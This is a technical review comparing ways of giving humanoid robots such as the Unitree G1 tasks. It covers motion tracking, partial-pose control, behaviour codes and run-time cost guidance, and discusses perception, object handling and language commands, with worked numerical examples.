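MaskedMimic lets the user specify only part of a motion. It first trains a controller to track complete reference motions. It then trains a second controller to reproduce the first one's actions while seeing only part of each reference, with different body parts and moments hidden each time. At run time, the user can specify just where the right hand should be and when, and the second controller produces the steps and balance needed to get it there.

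BeyondMimic's motion inpainting accepts much the same requests as MaskedMimic, but its model was not trained on partial goals, so it needs guidance to make the motion meet a sparse target. The drawback of MaskedMimic's approach is that the kinds of goal had to be chosen before training. MaskedMimic also ran only in simulation.

*METATRON* (Tessler, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a tool for programmers. Its base policy accepts body-part targets with deadlines, velocity commands and style cues, and stays frozen after training. A new skill needs no further training because it is a short program that sends the policy new targets at every control step. To make the robot wave, for example, a program could place the hand target to the left, then to the right, and repeat. AI coding agents can also write these programs.

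In a program of this kind, the programmer still has to specify where the hand should go. If a chair is in the way, the programmer has to calculate a target that avoids it, whereas BeyondMimic's obstacle cost needs only the distance to the chair.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, combined complete references and partial poses in one controller and ran it on a physical G1. They trained it on 2,971 hours of motion, nearly five times as much as SONIC. Training commands covered 14, 5, 3 or 1 points on the body, at up to five future moments. Like BeyondMimic, HoloMotion-2 predicts states and actions together. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion, which needs only five steps here. One prediction takes 6.4 milliseconds on a computer small enough for the robot to carry.

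HoloMotion-2's main training run took 979 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the tracker that served as its teacher. Most of that time went into reinforcement learning after distillation, which raised the average success rate on a benchmark of unseen motions from 48.9% to 76.8% across four categories of motion. BeyondMimic's merged model has no reinforcement learning stage after distillation. Adding one might improve it too, but HoloMotion-2's commands and network differ too much from BeyondMimic's to predict by how much.

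For household tasks, a separate vision-based model determined where HoloMotion-2 should move. The G1 fetched water from a refrigerator in 16 of 20 trials and delivered clothes in 17 of 20. These trials used detailed reference commands, whereas in boxing demonstrations a planner specified targets for only the pelvis, wrists and ankles.

New kinds of command remain the main difficulty. For table tennis, Liu and colleagues had to add an input for the point where the robot should hit the ball. The policy returned 62.5% of balls in simulation and sustained rallies of up to 18 returns on the real robot. Ground motions are also difficult. HoloMotion-2 completed only 28.7% of those in the benchmark, though every tracker it was compared with did worse.

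### A code for a learned skill

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller without a reference to follow or a particular task to perform. Its method, unsupervised reinforcement learning, produces a family of behaviours, each identified by a code of 256 numbers. After training, a short calculation finds the code for a new task. An earlier version of the method, in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), had controlled a humanoid only in simulation.

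The calculation depends on two networks. One, called B, converts any state of the robot into 256 numbers. The other, F, takes the current state s, an action a and a behaviour code z, and summarises where the robot will go if it takes that action and then continues with that behaviour. Training adjusts both networks so that multiplying their outputs number by number and adding up the results approximates how often the robot will visit a future state s′:

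F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ future visits to s′

The right-hand side is relative to how common s′ is in the training data, and later visits count for less. The value of a behaviour is the reward of every state it visits, weighted by how often it goes there. F is the same for every future state, so it can be taken outside the average:

value ≈ F(s, a, z) · average of [r(s′) · B(s′)]

The average on the right depends only on the reward r and serves as the code for the task. The policy was already trained to maximize F · z for each code z, so giving it this code makes it optimize for the reward.

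For example, suppose the codes have only two numbers and the operator wants the pelvis low.

| Stored state | Code from B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Crouching | (0.2, 1) | 1 |
| Sitting | (−0.4, 0.8) | 1 |

Multiplying each code by its reward and averaging the results gives the task code (−0.07, 0.60). Its dot product with the code for standing is −0.07, compared with 0.59 for crouching and 0.51 for sitting, so the policy favours actions that lead to crouching or sitting. The real calculation uses 400,000 stored states.

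For a target pose, the software uses only that pose's code from B. To follow a motion, it adds up the codes of the next few poses. The code for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their codes, and Li and colleagues used this to get the G1 to walk backwards with its arms raised.

This approach has two advantages over guidance. The reward can jump from 0 to 1, because the software doesn't have to calculate its slope, and the software can find the code before the robot starts moving. BFM-Zero also has no fixed horizon. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts about 13% as much as an immediate one.

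However, Li and colleagues describe the robot's state relative to its own position and heading. A code can mean "walk forward at 0.7 metres per second" but not "stand next to the door", because the state doesn't include the robot's location in the room. Another program would have to turn a route into a series of codes. BeyondMimic handles such goals directly with its waypoint and obstacle costs.

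BFM-Zero trained on LAFAN1 alone, using about 192 million simulated steps, or roughly 1,070 hours of movement. A single model let the physical G1 dance, walk, crouch, sit, and get up after someone pulled it to the ground.

Li and colleagues' measurements on six real motions correspond to a typical error of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation. They report a much smaller gap between the two, 0.0117 radians (0.7 degrees) per joint, but they seem to have divided a root of summed squares by the number of joints instead of by the square root of that number. Some of the gap comes from starting the real robot in an arbitrary pose.

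Turning a reward into a code is the least reliable part of BFM-Zero. Different samples of stored states can produce different codes for the same reward, and a few of these codes performed very poorly. Making the controller suitable for a real robot also lowered its score by 26% on reward tasks but only 2% on tracking.

When a code isn't good enough, software can search for a better one in simulation without changing the network. When the G1 tried to balance on one leg with an extra 4 kilograms on its torso, it hit something within five seconds. With an improved code, it balanced for more than 15 seconds.

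### A cost at run time

BeyondMimic's revised model learned from roughly as much human motion as BFM-Zero, and it needs only a formula and a suitable weight for each new task. Its main weakness in this comparison is that it is not trained on the task.

*UniPhys* applies the same approach to animated characters and also trains the model to follow text instructions. During training, it adds noise to the character's recent history so that the model learns to continue sensibly from a history that is slightly wrong. BeyondMimic has this problem on hardware, where drift in the robot's state estimate constantly introduces errors into its history. Training with noise might therefore make BeyondMimic less sensitive to drift, although UniPhys has only dealt with errors in simulation.

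| | What a new task requires | Training motion | Training effort | Evidence on a physical G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | A complete reference motion | 611 hours | About 21,500 GPU-hours | 123 of 124 motions |
| HoloMotion-2 | A complete motion or a few timed poses | 2,971 hours | 979 GPU-hours, plus a teacher | 33 of 40 household trials |
| BFM-Zero | A reward, pose or motion to convert into a code | 2.4 hours | 192 million simulated steps | Joint errors on 6 motions |
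| BeyondMimic (revised paper) | A cost function and its weight | About 2.5 hours | One run per recording, then the merged model | 30 tracked clips; demonstrations of guided tasks |

### Comparisons on the same task

Luo and colleagues tested BeyondMimic against SONIC, but only as a tracker, without guidance. They used the public code to retrain BeyondMimic's tracker on many motions at once, and it completed 82.0% of motions of unfamiliar kinds, compared with 98.5% for SONIC. The retrained tracker had learned from LAFAN1, which is far smaller than SONIC's dataset, and BeyondMimic's developers had designed the method to train each policy on a single recording.

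Liu and colleagues compared two controllers that accept partial poses, HoloMotion-2 and METATRON, in simulation. Each received five body-part targets at a time, with new targets every 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. HoloMotion-2 reached 99.7% of the targets with an average position error of 6.1 centimetres, while METATRON reached 96.3% with an average error of 12.9 centimetres. This is fair evidence that HoloMotion-2 follows sparse poses better, but it doesn't show whether poses are a better way to specify a task than costs or codes.

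Scores from separate papers are hard to compare even when the tests look identical. HoloMotion-2 repeated SONIC's velocity test and reported the same survival rate, 98.5%. But OpenHomie, which both papers used as a baseline, survived 43% of SONIC's trials and 34% of HoloMotion-2's. Since the same system's score differed by nine points between the two papers, small differences between papers can't establish which system is better.

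*SuperMimic* more cleanly tests a narrower question, whether practising a task helps. It compares two versions of a velocity controller that were trained in the same way except for the objective. One earned reward for matching the commanded velocity, while the other learned to reproduce recorded motions from the velocities in them. Across 672 commands, the typical error was 16% for the first version and 49% for the second, which also fell on seven fast turns.

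BeyondMimic's velocity errors of 12% to 14% look better than either, but SuperMimic's commands included fast sideways steps and turns. None of these studies tests a guided model, a skill code and a reference tracker on the same new task. A simple comparison would be to send one G1 around the same chairs with each controller, using the same position measurements, and count collisions and falls.

### Tracking in minutes

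In November 2025, training SONIC required a computing cluster. Less than a year later, *SuperMimic* exceeded SONIC's tracking score after three hours of training on one graphics processor. It needs less computation mainly because a learned model of how the robot's body moves replaces most of the trial and error.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs many attempts to find out which of the 29 joint commands caused a good result. SuperMimic trains a network to predict the robot's next state from its current state, the joint commands and conditions such as floor friction. Because this world model is a smooth function, the software can calculate how a small change in each command would affect the reward.

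For example, suppose the model has learned that the next speed is 0.9 times the current speed plus 0.2 times the command. At a speed of 0.5 and a command of 1, the next speed is 0.65. If the target is 1.0, the squared error is 0.1225, and its slope with respect to the command is 2 × (0.65 − 1.0) × 0.2 = −0.14. Raising the command by 0.1 should reduce the error by about 0.014. A single calculation gives the direction and size of the improvement for all 29 joints of a G1 at once.

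Training repeats three stages. The current policy moves the robot in an ordinary simulator, the world model learns from the results, and the policy improves by practising inside the world model for 32 steps (0.64 seconds) at a time. A critic estimates the reward beyond that point. Practice in the world model runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator, and using the slopes reduces the number of practice steps needed by a factor of about 64.

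One world model works for every motion because the robot's body is always the same. Its prediction error barely changed when the training data grew from 1 hour to 264 hours.

The comparison with SONIC has several limits. SuperMimic's developers scored both systems with their own reward and definition of failure, which SONIC had not trained for. Both systems had also trained on the benchmark's 129,514 motions, so the scores measure how well each one learned its training motions, not how well it handles new ones. SONIC also had to learn several input formats, and the seven days are the length of its whole training run, not the time it took to reach its final score.

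Differences in data and hardware explain little of the gap in GPU-hours. SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion data, and SuperMimic's processor was at most 5.5 times as fast as SONIC's. Dividing the 7,200-fold reduction by both numbers still leaves a factor of about 570.

A more controlled test, which used the same 40 LAFAN1 recordings and the same reward for both methods, supports the result. SuperMimic reached 82% of the maximum score in 1.2 hours on one processor. Standard reinforcement learning reached no more than 72% in 18 hours, even with eight processors.

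Training has become even faster since October. *BlinkMimic* (2026) learned all 40 LAFAN1 recordings in 3.4 minutes on one graphics processor, and *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) cut training time for motion tracking and walking on rough terrain to under a minute. *XMimic and XSoma* puts the training time for an unofficial version of SuperMimic on the same 40 recordings at about 1.5 hours.

For BeyondMimic, this removes much of the reason to train a separate policy for each recording, since a laboratory could now train one tracker on all the recordings and distil that instead. It also shortens training for a specific task, which weakens one of the arguments for guidance, because avoiding retraining matters much less when it takes a few minutes rather than a week.

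### Why accurate tracking is hard to scale

*OmniXtreme*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, examines the problem of a tracker losing accuracy as it learns more motions, which would limit the benefit of efficient training. The paper identifies two barriers, one in training and one in the robot's motors.

Training one network on many motions is hard because different motions require conflicting changes to it. An adjustment that improves a slow walk can spoil a backflip, so the policy learns cautious movements between the two. Wang and colleagues used BeyondMimic's reinforcement-learning method to train one policy on LAFAN1 and about 60 extreme motions, and the policy completed 83.0% of the motions in simulation. OmniXtreme completed 98.5%. It trains a specialist policy for each motion and then distils the specialists into a large flow-matching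 model, much as BeyondMimic distils its tracking policies.

SuperMimic casts doubt on how general this barrier is. It trained one fairly simple network on all its motions together, without specialists, and the longer of its two main runs ended with no failures, even on the 44 flips that SONIC had failed to perform. The conflict between motions therefore seems to depend heavily on the training method. It does occur in standard reinforcement learning, as SONIC's failed flips also suggest.

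The motor barrier appears only on the physical robot. Simulators commonly give each motor a fixed torque limit, but a real motor can produce less torque at high speed. Suppose a motor can produce up to 100 newton-metres at speeds up to 10 radians per second, and this maximum then falls linearly to zero at 20 radians per second. At 15 radians per second, the motor can produce only 50 newton-metres, but a policy trained with a fixed limit might command 100 at that speed in the middle of a flip.

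Wang and colleagues therefore added a small second network that corrects the commands. They trained it with realistic motor limits, stronger disturbances and a penalty for braking too hard with the knees, because this can trigger the robot's electrical protection. On the real G1, adding the motor limits was enough to make flips stable. Breakdancing also needed the stronger disturbances, and acrobatics needed all three changes. In simulation, the whole correction stage raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, so it would have seemed almost unnecessary if they had tested only there.

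On the robot, the finished policy succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts (91.1%) at 24 extreme motions. Success rates ranged from 80.0% for acrobatics to 96.4% for flips. These numbers are more informative than BeyondMimic's demonstrations of similar motions because they include the failures.

SuperMimic is fast, but its world model learns only from a simulator, so it reproduces any errors in how the simulator models the motors. Its hardware results cover only four motions, though two are flips.

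### Choosing how to give the robot a task

A reference motion is the best choice when somebody already knows what the whole body should do, as in dance, remote control by a person wearing motion trackers, or any routine an actor can record. Reference trackers also have the best success rates on hardware and now take little compute to train. With a good planner, they can handle ordinary walking commands too, so guidance adds little for a robot that only needs to follow a joystick.

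Partial poses suit tasks that depend on where the hands or feet are at particular moments, such as pressing a pedal. A controller trained on such goals should be more accurate than one steered by a cost function, and the programmer doesn't have to find a guidance weight. The approach works only if the goals resemble those used in training.

A skill code suits goals that describe the robot itself, such as a posture, a speed or a wrist height, and that stay the same for a while. It is especially convenient for goals that are easy to check but hard to express as a smooth formula. BFM-Zero can recover from falls, which also makes a skill code attractive where people may bump into the robot. It is a poor fit for precise movements, and for goals tied to places in a room unless another program handles the route.

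A cost function applied at run time is most useful when the goal depends on surroundings that nobody could have recorded in advance. If a person moves a chair while the robot is walking, an obstacle cost can change the position of every limb at the next control step, without anyone specifying a new pose. This works only if the robot has the chair's location, the necessary movements are close to ones it has learned, and the solution lies within the next 0.64 seconds. For a task that comes up every day, an engineer can use a cost function to try it out and then train a dedicated controller.

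## What general-purpose humanoid control still requires

A general-purpose humanoid would do ordinary jobs in unfamiliar places. It would need to perceive its surroundings, handle objects, follow instructions given in words, plan minutes ahead and recover from mistakes. BeyondMimic provides the whole-body movement and short-range steering that all of these abilities depend on, but leaves most of the rest to people and other equipment.

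| Ability | What BeyondMimic provides |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the surroundings | Nothing in the obstacle and waypoint tests, where external motion capture supplies the positions |
| Handling objects | Goals for hand positions, but no practice with objects |
| Following instructions | A cost function, which an engineer has to write |
| Planning over minutes | Steering over the next 0.64 seconds |
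| Recovering from mistakes | Balance recovery, but no check on whether the task is succeeding |

### Perceiving the ball and the ground

A walking humanoid's camera shakes with every step and often loses sight of what the robot needs to see. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, trained a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, the Booster T1, to play soccer under these conditions. A detector finds the ball in the camera image 25 times a second, and a policy uses the ball's position to command the joints 50 times a second. The team trained the policy in simulation with the kinds of errors a real detector makes, including missing the ball completely.

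The policy compresses the last second of observations into 64 numbers. During training, a second network reconstructs the ball's true position from those numbers, which trains the policy to keep an accurate estimate of where the ball is. In the last second before a kick, this reduced the typical error in the estimate from 34 to 19 centimetres. The robot's foot is about 23 centimetres long, so an error of 34 centimetres could easily make it miss the ball.

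The physical robot scored on 80% to 90% of its attempts from the front of the field and 60% to 70% from the back, with ten attempts from each position, and it never fell. In simulation, it still kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials after losing sight of it for up to 0.3 seconds just before the kick. When it lost sight of the ball for longer, it failed to kick it in about 40% of trials. *Science Robotics* published the work, and a university team used the controller to win two robot soccer championships in 2025. But the policy receives information only about the ball and the goal, so it can't respond to other players.

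A household robot also has to perceive the ground. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PGMT*, gave a G1 motion tracker a height map of the two-metre square around the robot, which the robot builds with its own lidar. The reference motions come from flat ground, so on stairs the correct foot position differs from the recorded one. The reward therefore ignores part of the error in the lower body:

counted error = max(0, actual error − allowance)

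If the allowance is 10 centimetres and a step makes the robot place its foot 12 centimetres higher than in the recording, only 2 centimetres count as an error. The allowance is larger on more difficult terrain, but the arms still have to follow the recording closely.

In simulation, the robot completed 87.8% of 30-second trials on varied terrain, up from 40.0% before it trained on such terrain. A version trained on the same terrain without the height map completed 86.5%, so most of the improvement came from practising on rough ground. The map helped more on the hardest stairs, where the full system succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 65% to 70% for versions with reduced or altered perception. The physical G1 climbed boxes up to 37 centimetres high.

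A height map records the shapes of objects but not their purpose, so a 30-centimetre box that the robot is supposed to pick up looks much like a step it could climb.

### Handling objects

To preserve contact with objects during retargeting, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, connect points on the body, the object and the ground in a mesh. They describe each point by its offset from the average of its neighbours:

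L(p_i) = p_i − average of neighbouring points

The software then finds a pose that changes these offsets as little as possible without letting the robot pass through objects, exceed its joint limits or slide a planted foot.

For example, a person's elbow might be 30 centimetres along a line, with their hand touching a box at 50. If the hand's neighbours are the elbow and one point on the box at 50, their average position is 40, so the hand's offset from that average is 10. If the robot's shorter forearm puts its elbow at 38, the average becomes 44, and the same offset would put the hand at 54, which is 4 centimetres inside the box. With four neighbouring points on the box instead of one, the error shrinks to 1.6 centimetres, which is why the team samples objects more densely than the body. The rule against passing through objects corrects most of the remaining error.

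Yang and colleagues then trained policies with BeyondMimic's reward weights and settings, adding a reward for keeping the object on its recorded path. Xiaoyu Huang and C. Karen Liu worked on both projects. In simulation, the policies succeeded in 82.2% of object-handling trials. Policies trained the same way on motions converted by three other methods succeeded in 71.3%, 50.8% and 3.9% of trials, so the quality of the contact in the reference motion matters a great deal. The test allowed the object to be misplaced by up to 1 metre and 45 degrees before ending a trial, so the 82.2% success rate doesn't imply precise placement.

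In one 30-second sequence, a physical G1 carried a 4.6-kilogram chair to a platform, climbed from the chair onto the platform, then jumped off and rolled. The policy received no information about the chair or the platform. It followed a reference motion that depended on both being in the right places, so it would not detect a change in the chair's position.

*DreamControl* (Kalaria, Harithas et al., 2025) also uses guided diffusion, but before training instead of while the robot runs. Its diffusion model generates human motions in which, for example, the wrist reaches a chosen point at a chosen time. The software adapts each motion to the G1's body, places an object where the hand will arrive, and trains a policy to follow the motion and complete the task. The policy that runs on the real robot receives the object's position instead of the reference motion.

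In simulation, this approach picked up an object 95.4% of the time. Following the reference motion without a task reward succeeded 87.5% of the time, and using hand-designed task rewards without the motion succeeded only 15.1% of the time. On the other ten tasks, which included opening doors and drawers, following the motion alone succeeded at least 96% of the time. Most of the success therefore came from having a suitable reference motion, although the researchers had already matched the object's position to that motion.

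The physical G1 was more limited. Its object detector was slow, so the software located the object only in the first camera image. For most object tasks, the team also froze the robot's legs to keep that position accurate. Those tests therefore didn't include walking and grasping at the same time, the combination that makes such tasks so hard for a humanoid.

*Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines walking with handling objects. It uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Here, the model outputs small wrist movements, commands to open or close the hand, and simple instructions to walk, turn, stand or squat, which a separate walking controller carries out. The model learned each task from 100 demonstrations on a remotely controlled robot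 and 300 recordings of people doing the same task with a camera on their heads.

In places where only people had made recordings, the G1's average score was 82%, compared with 31% for a model trained only on robot demonstrations. The score gives partial credit, so it doesn't show where tasks failed. Over 20 trials per task, the robot placed a pillow on a bed in 95% of trials and threw away trash in 75%, but moved a toy between tables in only 55% and put a toy in a cart in 50%. In the cart task, it always reached the display but then grasped the toy in only 60% of trials.

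Walking also makes grasping harder to learn, because the robot stops in a slightly different place each time and so sees the object from a different angle. Shi and colleagues estimate that such tasks need two to three times as many demonstrations as similar tasks for a robot with a fixed base.

### Following instructions

*Commanding Humanoid by Free-form Language* (Liu, Ji et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn an instruction into a sequence of motion tokens, each representing a short piece of movement. The same tokens describe human and robot movement, so the model can learn what instructions mean from human recordings even when a G1 could not perform the recorded motion. A separate controller turns the tokens into motor commands.

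The language model first breaks a complicated instruction into simpler steps. In the final training stage, a simulated robot carries out the movements the model proposes, and the model earns reward for movements that are physically feasible and match the text. This stage raised the success rate in simulation from 68.6% to 87.6%. The system also ran on a physical G1 and a Booster T1.

However, success here mainly means that the robot could perform the movement, whether or not it was what the user asked for. In a separate test, an automatic system tried to match each movement to its description, and the correct description was among its top three choices only 44.7% of the time. That was better than the competing systems, but the model could still often misunderstand requests. The model also has no camera input, so it can make a robot wave when asked, but it would need another system to find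 the box if told to "pick up the blue box."

### Long jobs and mistakes

If a household job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time. One retry per step would raise the job's success rate to 97.5%, provided the robot notices each failure, can undo it, and is no more likely to fail the second time.

To retry a failed step, a robot must keep track of the task and check the result of each step. HomeBody uses its vision-language model for both. Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (2025) used a learned behaviour model to take Atlas through a long, continuous sequence of walking and handling objects, though one video can't show how often such a sequence works.

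The movement controller can handle some mistakes itself. Li and colleagues start a growing share of PGMT's training episodes from post-fall poses, so the same policy that tracks motions can also get the robot back on its feet. But to finish its task after dropping a plate, the robot also has to recognise that it dropped the plate and decide whether to pick it up, fetch another or ask for help.

### Should movement be a separate layer?

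Some researchers see whole-body movement as a reusable foundation. A higher-level model would choose goals and pass them to a controller already trained to move the robot. In an IEEE RAS interview, Lujie Yang of Amazon's robotics group distinguishes physical intelligence, the ability to move and interact reliably, from the cognitive intelligence of systems such as vision-language models. She expects that combining them could produce robots that reason about tasks and carry them out. Zhengyi Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA likewise built SONIC around a general motion tracker that takes commands from other systems.

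PGMT, by Hongyi Li, Guillaume Sartoretti and colleagues, argues for reusing one policy with different sources of commands. It shows that the same policy can follow a joystick, a person wearing motion trackers or software that assembles recorded motions, while adjusting the footsteps to the terrain. BeyondMimic could play a similar role if a language model chose its cost functions and filled in the targets. Laboratories could then improve the language model without teaching the robot to balance again.

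Other researchers think sensing and contact are too closely tied to movement for this division to work well. Yushi Wang, Mingguo Zhao and their colleagues argue that separate modules produce disjointed movements. Their soccer robot needed about 1.5 seconds to reach and kick a ball from any direction, while a rule-based competitor took 2 to 5 seconds. They also trained the network that estimates the ball's position only after the policy had finished learning. Its estimates were no better than the raw detections, which suggests the policy doesn't develop a good estimate unless its training requires one.

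Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Whole-body Parkour*, criticise motion trackers for ignoring the environment and report a benefit from building perception into the controller. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with contact, since a fixed reference motion makes it hard for a soccer robot to adapt to different ball positions and strike timings. *BRACE* (2026) points out that trackers learn from people walking on level ground and carrying nothing. Its own controller accepts commands for hand force as well as body motion. Kalaria and colleagues call BeyondMimic's guidance "coarse" and say the system leaves out object interaction and long-range planning.

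The evidence for training everything together is weaker than it first appears. The rule-based soccer player used the robot's built-in walking controller, so some of its delay may have come from slower footwork. The learned soccer player also used a separate ball detector, and only its policy was trained to cope with the detector's errors. *DAVIS* (2026) goes further by feeding depth images from the robot's head directly into a soccer policy.

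The evidence for a separate layer is also incomplete. Following joystick commands over stairs doesn't require the robot to grip anything, and Shi and colleagues' layered system did worst when it had to handle objects precisely. Their study doesn't show whether a jointly trained system would have done better.

A separate movement layer still looks workable, but it needs training with contact and imperfect sensing, and it must accept goals that involve more than body positions. The higher-level model also has to learn what the body can do. Liu and colleagues' language model improved greatly from feedback in simulation, even though the controller below it was already trained. In this compromise between the two positions, the layers stay separate but at least one learns from the other.

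### Carrying a box around a chair

Suppose someone asks a G1 to put a box by the window, but a chair is in the way. BeyondMimic's cost functions could express some parts of this task.

| Part of the job | What a cost function could express | What else the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Nothing | A model that connects the words to a particular box and place |
| Walk to the box | Position and heading | A measurement of where the box is |
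| Put both hands on the box | Hand positions | Suitable reaching motions and control of the palms |
| Grip and lift | The path of the hands | Control of force and practice with loads |
| Go around the chair | Distance between the chair and the robot or box | The chair's position, and a route if the detour is long |
| Check that the box arrived | Nothing | A way to see or feel the box |

Going around the chair suits a cost function best. The engineer would have to include the box in the obstacle calculation, since it sticks out in front of the robot and could hit the chair even when the body has plenty of room. If the hands hold the middle of two opposite sides, the centre of the box is halfway between them:

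c = ½ · (p_left + p_right)

The software can place imaginary spheres around c, the midpoint between the hands, and apply the usual obstacle cost to them. If the sphere centred on c has a clearance of 25 centimetres, the cost pushes it away from the chair with a strength of 4. Each hand accounts for half of c's position, so each receives a push of 2. The model can then move the arms, turn the body or take a wider path.

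Another term can keep the hands the right distance apart. For a box 40 centimetres wide, it would be

G_width = ½ · (‖p_left − p_right‖ − 0.4)²

This term controls the distance between the hands but not how hard they press. Suppose the box weighs 2 kilograms and the coefficient of friction between the palms and the cardboard is 0.5. Each hand then has to press inwards with about 20 newtons to hold the box by friction alone. A hand that only touches the box is in the same position as one that presses hard enough to hold it, so the term has the same value for both.

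Gripping a box takes different motor commands from just touching it. If the force acts 25 centimetres from a joint, pressing with 20 newtons requires a torque of 5 newton-metres. At a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, the joint's target angle has to be about 7 degrees beyond its actual angle. BeyondMimic's costs apply to predicted states, so they can't specify this offset directly. An engineer could set the hand targets slightly inside the box, but the model has no examples of gripping from which to learn the right commands.

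The load also affects balance. If a 35-kilogram robot holds the 2-kilogram box 30 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward 1.6 centimetres. The variations in BeyondMimic's training might be enough to cope with that. A 4.6-kilogram object held at the same distance would move the centre of mass 3.5 centimetres, leaving less margin, especially if the object swings. Yang and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by training their policies with simulated objects weighing between 0.1 and 2 kilograms.

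Perception gets harder once the robot picks up the box, because the box may block its view of the chair. The soccer policy's one-second memory would be too short for a slow walk around furniture, so the robot would need to store the chair's position on a map. It would also need to update the map if somebody moved the chair while the robot couldn't see it.

One way to extend BeyondMimic would be to include box-carrying policies among those it distils and add the box's position to the predicted state. The model could then learn how the hands, body and box move together, and a cost function could use the box's position. The real robot would also need a sensor to track the box. Without one, the software would have to infer the box's position from the hands, and if the robot dropped the box, it would keep steering around obstacles as if the robot were still holding it.
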